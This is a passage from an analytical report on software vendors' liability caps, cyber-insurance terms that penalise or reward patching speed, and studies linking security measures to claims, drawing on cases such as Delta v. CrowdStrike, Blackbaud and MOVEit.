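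The code gives a customer waiting for a patch some help. An "as is" clause does not normally cancel a specific written promise, so a repair deadline should survive it, although the cap still limits the damages. If the contract's only remedy "fails of its essential purpose", the buyer regains the code's ordinary remedies. This could happen if a vendor promised only to repair defects and then left one open for a year. Many courts, however, treat the exclusion of consequential loss as a separate term and still enforce it.

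In *Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), Washington's Supreme Court enforced a software licence that limited the customer's recovery to the licence fee, even though the vendor knew of the bug that caused the loss and had already sent a fixed version to some other customers. The bug, in Timberline's estimating program, had led Mortenson, a building contractor, to bid $1.95 million too little for a project.

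### Ways around a cap

A customer may sue for negligence to avoid the cap, because the duty to take reasonable care exists independently of any contract. The economic loss rule usually prevents one party to a contract from suing the other in negligence for purely financial harm, as opposed to injury or damage to other property. The parties could have divided that risk in their contract, and courts don't want a negligence suit to undo what they agreed. States apply the rule differently, and some allow the suit if the vendor also broke a duty that did not come from the contract.

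Courts may refuse to enforce a liability cap in cases of fraud, wilful misconduct and, in many states, gross negligence. New York's highest court described gross negligence in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing" or shows reckless indifference to the rights of others. A fire-alarm company's dispatcher had disregarded signals from a burning skyscraper, and the court let a jury decide whether this was gross negligence. A software vendor that ignored repeated warnings about attacks on an unpatched server would be in a similar position, but one that missed a repair deadline by a week while testing the patch almost certainly would not.

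California's Civil Code bars contracts that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this also bars clauses that limit damages for wilful injury. But parties can still limit damages for a breach of contract, even a deliberate one. A vendor that decides a security fix isn't worth the money may therefore keep its liability cap, unless its conduct also violated a duty independent of the contract.

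### England's reasonableness test

English courts can strike out a cap between two businesses if it is unreasonable. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies a reasonableness test to clauses that limit liability for negligence, and to clauses in one side's written standard terms that limit liability for breach of contract. Courts look at what the parties knew when they signed, their bargaining strength, the vendor's resources and whether it could have bought insurance to cover the liability.

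In *St Albans v ICL*, a fault in ICL's software led a local council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The council claimed £1.3 million, and ICL argued that the contract capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge refused to apply the cap, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed about the cap but reduced the damages.

The same court upheld a cap of about £104,600 in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), where the customer claimed roughly £5.5 million. Both companies were experienced and had negotiated the deal, and the judges did not think a court should rewrite it. A customer that accepts a vendor's standard form without discussion therefore has a better chance of defeating the cap than one that negotiates and agrees to a low one. A customer cannot rely on the Act if English law governs the contract only because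 the parties chose it, as can happen when a foreign company buys from a foreign vendor.

### Delta, Clorox and gross negligence

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for detecting intruders, crashed millions of Windows machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting roughly 1.3 million people, ASIS International reported. Delta put its cost at $550 million, less $50 million it saved on fuel, according to Gizmodo.

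CrowdStrike's June 2022 contract with Delta limits its liability and excludes consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to limit any award to "single-digit millions", less than 2% of Delta's claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. To recover more, Delta must show gross negligence or another wrong that the cap does not cover. It alleges that CrowdStrike skipped routine tests and sent an update to every customer at once instead of in stages.

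In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe, in Georgia, allowed Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence, computer trespass and part of its fraud claim to proceed. But she was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for escaping the economic loss rule. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reported CrowdStrike's view that the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely find between companies that bargain at arm's length. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report CrowdStrike filed in March 2026, described the parties as still gathering evidence.

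Delta alleges in its trespass claim that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. If a vendor wants to install urgent patches on a customer's machines to meet a repair deadline, the contract should give it permission and require it to test each patch and release it in stages.

Passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike and so faced no liability cap, also sued the company. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their suit because federal airline law overrides such claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. The passengers had appealed by the time of CrowdStrike's annual report.

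Clorox is suing its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, for $380 million over a 2023 attack that disrupted Clorox's production. Clorox alleges that a hacker called the help desk and asked for employees' login details, and that Cognizant's staff supplied them. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk role and not to manage security, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

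The clause that describes Cognizant's services may therefore matter more than any other. If it required staff to verify callers, Clorox has a strong claim for breach. Only about $50 million of its claim is for dealing with the attack. Most of the rest is for being unable to ship products, and an exclusion of consequential loss, if the contract has one, could remove that part. This risk is a reason to plead gross negligence as well as breach of contract, as Clorox did. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed its claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

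### Insurers that sue vendors

An insurer that has paid a customer's claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). The insurer gets the same rights the customer had, so any liability cap that applied to the customer also applies to the insurer.

An attacker entered Blackbaud's systems in February 2020, and the company didn't notice until May. The attacker copied files belonging to more than 13,000 customers. Insurers allege that some of the data was on obsolete servers that Blackbaud had left off its routine maintenance schedule, so nobody installed security updates on them. They also allege that employees had raised concerns. Blackbaud had promised only "commercially reasonable" security, with no repair deadline.

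Blackbaud gave customers a "toolkit" for working out what they had lost and whom they had to notify. Many instead hired lawyers and investigators and claimed on their own insurance. Travelers paid out about $1.56 million and Philadelphia Indemnity more than $600,000, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The insurers then sued Blackbaud. The trial judge dismissed the suit, partly because the insurers had pleaded the customers' claims together rather than separately.

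In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court revived *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (Seitz, 2026). The court reasoned that the customers had signed the same contract and suffered similar losses, and that the parties could sort out the details later. It left the liability cap for a later stage.

The exclusion of consequential loss is probably a bigger threat to the insurers' claims than the cap. Travelers is also claiming $550,000 for the part of the losses its customers bore, which brings its claim to an average of about $27,000 for each of its 78 customers. That is close to the cap's $25,000 minimum, so the cap would mainly reduce the larger claims. If the court decides that the cost of investigations and notices is consequential, the exclusion could remove nearly everything. The insurers argue that these are direct losses and that the exclusion is unenforceable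 anyway under New York law, which governs the contracts. The contracts also bar customers from transferring their rights without Blackbaud's consent, which Blackbaud says rules out the $550,000 claim.

Insurers are less likely to recover losses from a vendor that their policyholder never dealt with directly. Zoll, a medical company, bought email services from Fusion, which used Barracuda to archive the messages. After a breach at Barracuda exposed patients' data, Fusion's insurer, Axis, acquired Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda. A federal appeals court rejected them in November 2025 (Claims Journal, 2026). Zoll had no contract with Barracuda that could give it a right to recover its losses. Fusion did have a contract, but it could not sue for breach because it had not limited Barracuda's liability in its own customer contracts, as its agreement with Barracuda required.

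After the Blackbaud ruling, lawyers told Law360 they expected vendors to tighten their limits on liability and insurers to examine their policyholders' supplier contracts more closely. An insurer that does this may learn before a loss that a vendor's liability cap leaves it almost nothing to recover.

### MOVEit and people outside the contract

Some victims of a software flaw have never agreed to the vendor's terms. In May 2023 the criminal group Clop exploited a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, Progress Software's program for sending large files. Clop took data from more than 2,700 organisations, including records on over 90 million people. Progress released a patch on 31 May, days after the attacks began.

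More than a hundred class actions against Progress and its customers went to Judge Allison Burroughs in federal court in Massachusetts. In July 2025 she dismissed some claims in a group of test cases but let others proceed, including negligence claims against Progress. Progress's licence caps what its customers can recover, but most of these plaintiffs never signed it, so the cap doesn't apply to their claims. They have to prove that Progress owed them a duty of care and that the economic loss rule allows them to recover for the kind of harm they suffered.

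The customers are in a weaker position because they did accept the licence. Progress has told investors that some customers intend to seek indemnification and that an insurer has given notice of a subrogation claim. The cap applies to both, unless the claimants can show something like gross negligence. A repair deadline running from the flaw's discovery would probably not have helped, because Progress issued the patch within days of learning about the attacks. The negligence argument is that Progress should have found the flaw, which was a well-known type, before Clop did.

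### Terms a customer can negotiate

A customer with some bargaining power can ask for a higher cap on losses from security failures, which lawyers call a super-cap. It can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses, that has no cap if the vendor misses a repair deadline. Or the parties can agree on a high cap that shrinks while the vendor meets its deadlines.

The $4 million breach shows how each term changes the vendor's decision. As in the earlier service-credit example, a prompt repair costs the vendor $30,000, and a 20-day delay costs the customer $80,000 on average, here because the delay carries a 2% chance of the breach. Assume the customer always claims and wins.

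| Term | Vendor pays after a breach | Vendor's expected cost of delay | Is a $30,000 repair worth it to the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees, lost sales excluded | $600,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Cap of three years' fees, lost sales excluded | $1 million | $20,000 | No |
| Cap of three years' fees, lost sales covered | $1.8 million | $36,000 | Yes |
| Uncapped indemnity for a missed deadline | $4 million | $80,000 | Yes |
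| Cap of four years' fees, lost sales covered, shrinking to one year's fees while the vendor is on time | $2.4 million | $66,000 | Yes |

Tripling the cap achieves little if the exclusion stays, because the customer can still recover only its $1 million of direct loss. Customers who negotiate a super-cap should therefore list the losses it covers, including lost sales if the other side agrees. In this example, any cap above $1.5 million, or two and a half years' fees, makes a prompt repair cheaper than a delay, even if the cap is lower than the whole loss.

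Under a shrinking cap, a late vendor faces a 2% chance of paying $2.4 million, an expected cost of $48,000. Missing the deadline also raises its cap for breaches through other flaws. If the chance of such a breach over the rest of the year is 1%, an extra $1.8 million of exposure adds $18,000. The lower cap costs the customer nothing unless there is a breach. A vendor may be tempted to hide a late repair to keep the lower cap, so the customer needs the list of overdue flaws too. The contract should also let the cap shrink again after a few months without a miss. Otherwise, a vendor that has been late spends the rest of the year without this extra reason to hurry.

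These results depend on whether the customer can prove that the attacker used the flaw the vendor was late to fix. If it can do so only half the time, every expected cost halves. The vendor's expected cost under the three-year cap is then $18,000, which is too little. The shrinking cap is barely enough at $33,000, and the indemnity is easily enough at $40,000. Liquidated damages for each day of delay avoid the problem, because the customer only has to prove that the repair was late.

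An uncapped indemnity is the strongest term, but a small vendor may be unable to pay $4 million, so the customer should check that the vendor is insured. Large vendors resist the term. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that its indemnities generally cover claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property. It gives customers of one managed service a limited warranty for some breach costs and has bought insurance to cover those payments. The contract should also state that the indemnity is not subject to the liability cap. In one licence dispute that went to appeal (Delaware Courts), a jury awarded damages equal to an indemnification obligation, but the judges still applied the contract's cap.

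Insurance can weaken all of these terms. If the vendor's insurer pays everything above the first $250,000 of a loss, the vendor's own expected cost of delay is about $5,000 in every row of the table, at least until the insurer raises the vendor's premium. CrowdStrike has reported that insurance will cover everything it has offered customers to settle claims over the outage.

### Are low caps efficient?

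Vendors argue that low caps place each loss on the party best able to handle it. A hospital and a flower shop may pay the same price for the same program, but a failure costs the hospital far more. If the vendor bore both losses, it would have to raise the flower shop's price to cover the hospital's risk. Each customer knows its own exposure and can insure against it, while a vendor may face claims from thousands of customers on the same day. The CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's revenue of about $4 billion that year.

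Customers can buy insurance, but they may wait a long time for a payout. Southwest Airlines was still fighting one of its insurers over a 2016 computer failure in January 2026, when a court sided with the airline on a central question about which losses counted, according to Crowell & Moring. United Airlines is in a similar dispute over the CrowdStrike outage. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reported that the insurer told a court it owes nothing because others have already fully compensated United. Policies also limit cover for mass events. Insurance only moves the loss to the insurer, so it gives the vendor no reason to repair sooner unless the insurer can recover from the vendor, which a low liability cap prevents.

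A better argument for low caps is that when customers share a service, their claims add up, as service credits do. In the example, if three customers under the one-year cap would each claim, delay would cost the vendor $36,000, so it would repair on time. A vendor with thousands of customers could therefore have a strong incentive to repair on time even under a low cap.

But few customers will sue for a small capped sum, because a lawsuit can easily cost more than the $25,000 minimum in Blackbaud's contracts. The Delaware ruling on pooled claims matters because an insurer with 78 similar claims can afford a case that no single charity would bring. If courts elsewhere follow the ruling, vendors with low caps will pay more than they do now, even if no customer negotiates a higher cap.

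Vendors' fear of ruin justifies capping the total they owe for one event, but not capping each customer's recovery at a year's fees. Raising the cap to $1.5 million for each of 13,000 customers would expose a vendor to $19.5 billion, which no company of Blackbaud's size could pay. A shared limit of $50 million for all claims from one event would be far easier to insure. If delaying a $30,000 repair carried a 2% chance of a breach large enough to use up that limit, the delay would still cost the vendor $1 million on average, assuming its customers claimed.

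Low caps are easiest to justify for software that customers run themselves, once a patch exists, because the customer then decides how long the flaw stays open. They are hardest to justify for a hosted service like Blackbaud's, where the customer can't install the patch and may not know one is missing.

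## Tying insurance cover to the speed of patching

Customers that cannot recover a breach loss from a vendor often claim on their own cyber insurance. Insurers pay for much of the damage that late patching can cause. They can penalise slow patching or reward fast patching when a customer applies for cover, when they set the price and conditions, during the policy year, and when the customer makes a claim.

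### The application and the outside scan

*Cyber Insurance and End-of-Life Software* (HeroDevs, 2026) reports that application forms from before 2022 typically had 20 to 30 yes-or-no questions, while current ones have 40 to 60 and ask for documents as proof. HeroDevs sells security fixes for software that its makers no longer support, so it has a reason to make insurers sound strict. An applicant with good patching records may pay less. One with poor records may get a higher price, a refusal or a coinsurance clause, which makes the policyholder pay a percentage of any loss above its retention (the part it always pays first).

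On one insurer's form, applicants had to say whether they checked for patches weekly and installed them within 30 days. Many organisations can't truthfully answer yes, because they take longer than 30 days to fix even flaws that attackers are using. A yes-or-no form rewards exaggeration, at least until there is a claim. Applicants are safer if they attach their actual patching times and a list of the systems that take longer.

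Many insurers also scan the applicant's systems from the internet and compare the results with its answers. If they differ, the insurer can add an exclusion before it sells the policy, or cite the mismatch later when it disputes a claim. The scan covers only machines that outsiders can reach, so it will miss an internal database that is a year behind on patches.

Scans also raise false alarms, as Black Kite's test for the Rapid Reset flaw showed. Some insurers use Black Kite's data to decide whether to offer cover at all, although its research chief calls each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole", as Hinton reported. Applicants should ask to see the scan and correct any errors before the insurer quotes a price.

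### Price and conditions

Insurance premiums are a weak incentive to patch quickly, because insurers set them once a year and a late patch during the year does not change them. The savings are also small. A firm with a $40,000 premium and a 10% discount for fast patching would save $4,000, which would not pay for many weekends of overtime.

Competition limits how much extra insurers can charge firms that patch slowly, because those firms would probably move to a rival. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reported in October that cyber insurance prices were still falling despite the warnings about AI. HeroDevs says insurers have instead tightened policy wording, especially for firms that run unsupported software, and buyers are less likely to notice that than a higher price.

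An insurer can also renew a policy on condition that the firm fixes a particular problem. Firms typically get 30 days to submit a plan and 12 months to carry it out. That may be enough time to replace an old database, but if a firm's own programs depend on an unsupported software framework, rewriting them routinely takes 18 to 36 months.

### Warnings during the policy year

Some insurers keep scanning policyholders' systems after selling them cover, and alert them to dangerous flaws. Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs* reports that the company sent an average of 5.5 urgent alerts a month in 2024, covering 0.15% of published flaws, and that 90% of its policyholders received none. Such an alert is a better trigger for a patching deadline than a severity score, because the insurer has already judged the flaw urgent and found it on the policyholder's system, and the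 date of the notice is easy to prove.

Alerts can prevent losses even when the patch comes too late. During the SharePoint attacks of 2025, Coalition phoned policyholders and found that an attacker had already broken into one of them. Its staff removed the attacker's back door before anyone stole data or installed ransomware, according to *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (DiSabatino, 2025).

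A policyholder that ignores an alert may face no financial penalty until renewal or a claim. Coalition's Vanishing Retention rewards policyholders that act on alerts. Over a three-year period, an eligible policyholder's retention falls for each claim-free year in which it takes steps such as fixing critical flaws within 30 days of notice.

The reward is probably worth little in any one year. Suppose the retention is $100,000 and falls by a third after the first year. With a 4% annual chance of a claim, the firm would save about $1,300 a year on average. A lower retention also leaves the firm with less to lose from its next late patch. Still, the reward costs a struggling firm nothing, and it may get managers to read the alerts.

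### What a late patch costs at claim time

The best-known penalty is the Neglected Software Exploit Endorsement, an amendment to a standard policy that the large insurer Chubb introduced in 2021. It gives the policyholder 45 days to patch a flaw published as a CVE. If an attacker uses the flaw after that, Chubb still pays, but the policyholder's share of the loss rises at days 46, 90, 180 and 365. Chubb offered the same terms in the Nordic countries in 2022, and Hinton still cited the endorsement as an example of current practice in October 2026.

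Other insurers pay nothing after a deadline. Coalition describes a US insurer that excludes losses from flaws scoring above 8.0 on CVSS if the policyholder has not installed the patch within three weeks of its release. Another insurer covers 100% of the claim at first and gradually reduces that to zero. DiSabatino reported that some British and Canadian insurers have used a 30-day limit for flaws that score 8.

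Chubb negotiates the coinsurance percentages with each policyholder, so the scale below is invented. The policyholder has a $100,000 retention and suffers a $2 million loss. Its coinsurance on the $1.9 million above the retention is 0% up to day 45, 10% from day 46 and 25% from day 90. The last column shows what the same policyholder would pay under the three-week exclusion.

| Age of the patch when the attack comes | Coinsurance | Policyholder pays on the scale | Policyholder pays under the exclusion |
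|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 60 days | 10% | $290,000 | $2 million |
| 100 days | 25% | $575,000 | $2 million |

The exclusion is far harsher on day 60, but only for flaws that score above 8.0. The Cisco flaw that CISA listed in June 2026 did not meet that threshold.

Neither design makes a patch installed ten days after release cost a firm more than one installed the same day. Yet the first attack after a patch often comes within a month, well inside Chubb's 45-day grace period, and AI can make attackers faster still. Chubb defends the grace period by pointing out that even a well-run firm may be unable to install a patch within the first day or week. That is a good argument for a grace period of perhaps two weeks, but not for one of 45 days.

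In the earlier model of how long to wait before patching, insurance lengthens the best wait from about 1.5 days to about 17 at the higher attack rate. This assumes that an uninsured firm bears the whole $2 million loss, while an insured firm pays only its $100,000 retention and the cost of any outage that a faulty patch causes. The insured firm will have patched long before day 46, so the later steps of the scale do not affect its decision. They affect firms that forget a server for months, which do need pressure to patch.

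An insurer could apply the steps earlier for the few flaws that attackers are known to be using. In the model, 25% coinsurance from day 4 cuts the firm's best wait before patching from 17 days to about 8, and 50% cuts it to about 5. But the firm would then bear $575,000 or $1.05 million, respectively, of a loss it bought insurance to cover. The model leaves out costs that insurance rarely covers in full, such as lost customers, which already give insured firms some reason to patch quickly.

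Unsupported software needs its own rule because no patch will arrive. HeroDevs reports that Chubb's endorsement also applies to software that its maker has withdrawn or stopped supporting, but it is unclear which step of the scale applies when there is no patch date to count from. HeroDevs thinks the reasonable reading is that the harshest step applies from the first day. Before signing, a buyer should get the insurer's answer in writing and ask whether the 45 days can start before a patch exists.

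Many policies also discourage firms from upgrading after an attack. Nearly every US cyber policy excludes "betterment", the cost of replacing a damaged system with a better one. The insurer will pay to restore the old, vulnerable version, but the firm must pay for a supported one. After some attacks, however, the British insurer CFC pays up to 25% more than the cost of restoring the original system.

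### Should insurers refuse to pay for unpatched flaws?

Coalition argues that exclusions punish firms for failing at an impossible task. So many flaws score 8.0 or higher that about 60% of its policyholders had at least one that could trigger the three-week exclusion, but attackers use very few of these flaws. A patch may break a program the business depends on, so a firm may sensibly isolate the machine instead. Small firms may not have anyone who can tell which patches matter. Attackers also hide how they got in, so it can be hard to establish which flaw caused the loss.

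Coalition competes with the insurers that use these exclusions, and its affiliate sells security services. Its argument about the number of flaws is still strong, because a firm that spends its time on thousands of harmless flaws has less time for the dangerous ones. The difficulty of tracing an attack is less clearly a problem for policyholders, because an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If nobody can tell how the attacker got in, the insurer should have to pay, though the policyholder may still face a long and expensive dispute.

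Chubb argues that firms could prevent many losses by patching before criminals can attack, and that a scale of penalties makes them share the cost of delay without losing their cover. Fairness is another argument for penalties, because if the insurer pays every claim in full, careful policyholders pay for careless ones through their premiums. Coalition accepts part of this case, agreeing that insurance should not erase accountability.

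These arguments count much more against a broad exclusion based on severity than against a narrow penalty. An insurer could raise the policyholder's share of the loss only for flaws in the KEV catalog that it had specifically warned that policyholder about, and could accept isolating the machine instead of patching it. This would answer most of Coalition's objections and be less harsh than the exclusions some insurers already use. Brokers have resisted those exclusions, and Coalition says they are not yet common.

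### Three disputes over promised controls

An insurer does not need a patching exclusion to refuse a claim. It can also rely on what the policyholder said about its security.

In *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health System*, filed in California in 2015, the insurer tried to recover a $4.125 million settlement it had funded after patients' records became visible on the internet. The policy required the hospital group to maintain the controls described in its application, and excluded losses if it did not. The insurer cited, among other things, the group's answer to the application question about weekly checks and patches within 30 days. A judge dismissed the suit because the parties had not first tried to resolve the dispute out of court, as the policy required, and so did not decide whether the exclusion applied.

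Under wording like this, a buyer that answers "yes" to a question about patching makes a promise for the whole policy year. It could install almost every patch on time and still break that promise by missing one server. The buyer should ask for wording that reduces cover only if the late patch caused the loss.

In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), Travelers told a federal court in Illinois that it would not have insured the company, an electronics manufacturer, if it had known that the company did not use multi-factor authentication as it had certified. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The company agreed to end the dispute, and the court declared the policy void from its first day, according to HeroDevs.

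The company therefore lost all its cover, including cover for claims that had nothing to do with the false answer. A false answer about patching could have the same result, although the insurer would have to show that the answer was false when the firm gave it. Old scan reports would often be enough, as would a large company's own records of the flaws it chose to leave open. If a firm tells its insurer about these flaws, the insurer cannot argue that the firm hid them.

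Hamilton, Ontario, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024, and the recovery cost reached 18.3 million Canadian dollars. The city's insurer refused the claim because the city had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication, and an outside review found that the refusal was consistent with the policy. City councillors later learned that the insurer had asked for multi-factor authentication in late 2022.

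An insurer could treat a firm's promise to patch as broken until the firm has patched every machine, including any it had forgotten. If an insurer asks for a control that the firm cannot introduce everywhere by renewal, the firm should ask for a written extension that lists the remaining machines, rather than assume that visible progress will protect its cover.

### What has changed since April 2026

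Insurers have changed their questions more than their terms since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Airmic's *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026), a June briefing by two brokers at WTW for an association of risk managers, found no evidence that the model had directly changed prices or the structure of policies. The brokers expected insurers to look harder at how quickly firms find and fix critical flaws, what they do when they can't patch at once, and whether they run unsupported software. Claims Journal's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Could Show Holes in Short Term, Says Fitch* (2026) reported that in April the credit-rating agency Fitch also expected insurers to keep adjusting their contract language and to use security assessments in deciding whom to cover.

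Some existing policy conditions could now matter more. The WTW brokers pointed to "failure to patch" conditions, which limit or deny cover if the policyholder does not install updates within a reasonable time, and to similar conditions about known flaws. A reasonable time might have meant a month in 2021. If attackers now need only hours to exploit a flaw, an insurer can argue that it means days, and the policyholder may not learn which reading applies until its claim is in dispute.

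CISA's directive gives insurers a three-day deadline to cite in that argument. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, explained that the directive does not bind private companies, but insurers often treat government standards as a reference point, so the deadline gives them a sharper measure of an applicant's patching. This is a forecast, and an insurer that insisted on three days while premiums were falling would probably lose customers.

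The bigger risk is that an insurer adopts the three-day deadline without the rest of CISA's table, which allows far longer for most flaws. A buyer whose policy requires patches within "a reasonable time" should ask the insurer to replace that phrase with fixed numbers of days or with the whole table.

### When one flaw hits thousands of policyholders

A firm that patches on time can still have less cover than it expects if the same attack hits many other firms. Insurers call this correlated loss. One exploit for a popular program could bring an insurer thousands of claims in a week, whereas a burglary brings one. Chubb warns that an attack on a widely used platform could cost more than the insurance industry can cover.

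Chubb therefore sets separate limits, retentions and coinsurance for what it calls widespread events. These include large cloud outages and attacks through tampered software from trusted suppliers (such as the 2020 SolarWinds attack), severe zero-days (such as the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers) and severe known flaws that firms have not patched. Incident response costs do not count against the widespread-event limit until the incident is clearly a widespread event.

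Suppose the insured firm in the example has a $1 million limit for widespread events. It would bear $1 million of a $2 million loss from such an event even if the patch were only ten days old, compared with $100,000 in an ordinary attack. For a zero-day, the limit gives the firm a reason to prepare mitigations but not to patch faster.

For a known flaw, the lower limit encourages faster patching than the sliding scale does. If the firm expects an attack through the flaw to be widespread, its best wait before patching falls from 17 days to about 5. Insurers designed these limits to protect their own solvency, so the faster patching is a side effect, and it happens only if the firm has read that part of its policy. The effect could matter more if AI makes exploits easier to write, because an attacker who can automate an attack has little reason to stop at a few victims.

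### Could an AI exclusion apply to an AI-assisted attack?

Several insurers have started to exclude losses connected with AI, which raises the question of whether they would cover an attack in which a criminal used AI to write the exploit. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a report published in September 2026, for which Romanosky and Robinson of RAND, a research institute, examined insurers' filings with US regulators. Some insurers exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and the largest group does not mention AI in its policies. RAND warns that customers of this last group may still be covered but are more likely to end up in a dispute.

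AI exclusions vary widely in breadth. Optional forms from ISO, which writes standard wording for the US industry, took effect in January 2026. They exclude injury, property damage and certain other harms caused by generative AI, and would not normally affect a ransomware claim under a cyber policy. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which applies to the use, development and deployment of AI. Unless a policy with such wording limits "use" to the policyholder's own, an insurer could argue that the exclusion also applies to an attacker's use of AI.

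For now, that argument would mostly arise outside cyber insurance. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* reported that broad AI exclusions have appeared in cover for directors, professional mistakes, employment disputes and crime, but that cyber policies were not yet a concern. The WTW brokers agreed that standard cyber policies cover an attack whatever tools the attacker used. But a breach can also lead to claims under other policies. If shareholders sue a company's directors over a breach that began with an AI-written exploit, the directors' insurer might try to rely on a broad exclusion.

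One way AI could cause losses for many policyholders at once, according to RAND, is by strengthening ordinary cyberattacks, for instance through faster exploit development. The risk of such losses could tempt cyber insurers to add an exclusion of their own. George Grimshaw, a broker at Clear Group, said insurers were already discussing whether to keep covering AI-enabled attacks automatically (Garlick, 2026, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*). He thought that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, might require an exclusion, as it did for some state-backed cyberattacks. Another broker in the same article expected AI to produce more competent attackers but not much more advanced attacks.

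An exclusion for AI-assisted attacks would be a poor way to encourage patching, because it would treat a firm that patched within a day the same as one that waited a year. It would also be hard to apply, since investigators can rarely tell from an exploit whether a person or a model wrote it. As AI becomes a normal tool for writing code, the exclusion could eventually apply to nearly every attack, leaving insurers little cover to sell.

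Insurers seem reluctant to apply AI exclusions. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* reports, citing sources, that insurers that have filed these exclusions in the US have not often used them. An insurer that files an exclusion may use it but does not have to. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. A buyer can avoid some of the uncertainty by asking for a sentence confirming that an attacker's use of AI does not reduce cover. Since March 2024, Coalition has offered an endorsement that expressly covers security failures related to AI.

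## Whether insurers' requirements make organisations safer

Discounts, penalties and conditions in a cyber policy can speed up patching only if insurers ask for measures that work and policyholders carry them out. Insurers have fairly good evidence about which measures are associated with fewer claims. There is much less evidence that policy terms change what policyholders do, and hardly any that losses have fallen as a result.

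### Which measures go with fewer claims

The best-known attempt to find out is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published by the broker Marsh McLennan in 2023. The company matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the claim rate among companies that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means that companies without the measure were twice as likely to have a claim.

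The ratio was 2.19 for a target of patching high-severity flaws (CVSS 7.0 to 8.9) within seven days, which only 24% of companies had. If the target caused the whole difference and every company adopted it, claims would fall by nearly half.

That is very unlikely. The question was about a target, which a company can miss every month. The ratio for patching critical flaws within seven days was lower, at 1.57, although critical flaws should matter more. A company that aims to fix high-severity flaws within a week almost certainly aims to fix critical ones that fast too. The question about high-severity flaws therefore probably identified the best-run quarter of companies, which had fewer claims for many reasons.

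The analysts tested each measure separately, though they warned that companies tend to adopt them together. Their method also gave a ratio of 0.85 for requiring multi-factor authentication on administrators' accounts, which, taken literally, would mean that this protection makes claims more likely. Their count included incidents that clients reported but that led to no insured loss, and careful companies may report such incidents more often.

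Other studies have found an effect in the same direction. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), by Woods and Seymour, reviews 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven by academics. Patching speed was consistently the second-best predictor of security problems, after how much of a company's equipment outsiders can reach. Woods and Seymour have both worked for Coalition, and they acknowledge that none of the industry studies went through ordinary peer review. They also point out, reasonably, that the results favour routine maintenance over products the industry could sell.

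The review reports two figures from Coalition's 2023 claims data. Policyholders with at least one unrepaired critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. In 2025, 1.54% of Coalition's policyholders had a claim and the average loss was $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Even if the ratios measured cause and effect, and a client with neither problem had a 1.5% chance of a claim, an unrepaired flaw would add about $570 a year to the insurer's expected losses and unsupported software about $4,700. Savings of this size can't fund a large discount, and they give the insurer about eight times as much financial reason to press for new software as for one more patch.

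Company size probably explains part of the 33%. A company with more machines is more likely to have missed a patch on one of them and is also a more attractive target. The review includes an academic study of web hosting companies by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2017). The number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, such as phishing sites, and dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. Abuse of a web host is a different harm from an insured loss, but a comparison of claims that ignores size can still give the wrong answer.

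Gandal and colleagues (2023) surveyed Israeli firms and reported a larger effect. About 80% of firms without six basic measures had suffered an attack in the previous year, against 42% of firms with all six. The measures included installing updates and avoiding unsupported software. The firms reported their own security and attacks. The researchers did not give separate effects for each measure, so patching may account for much of the gap or very little of it.

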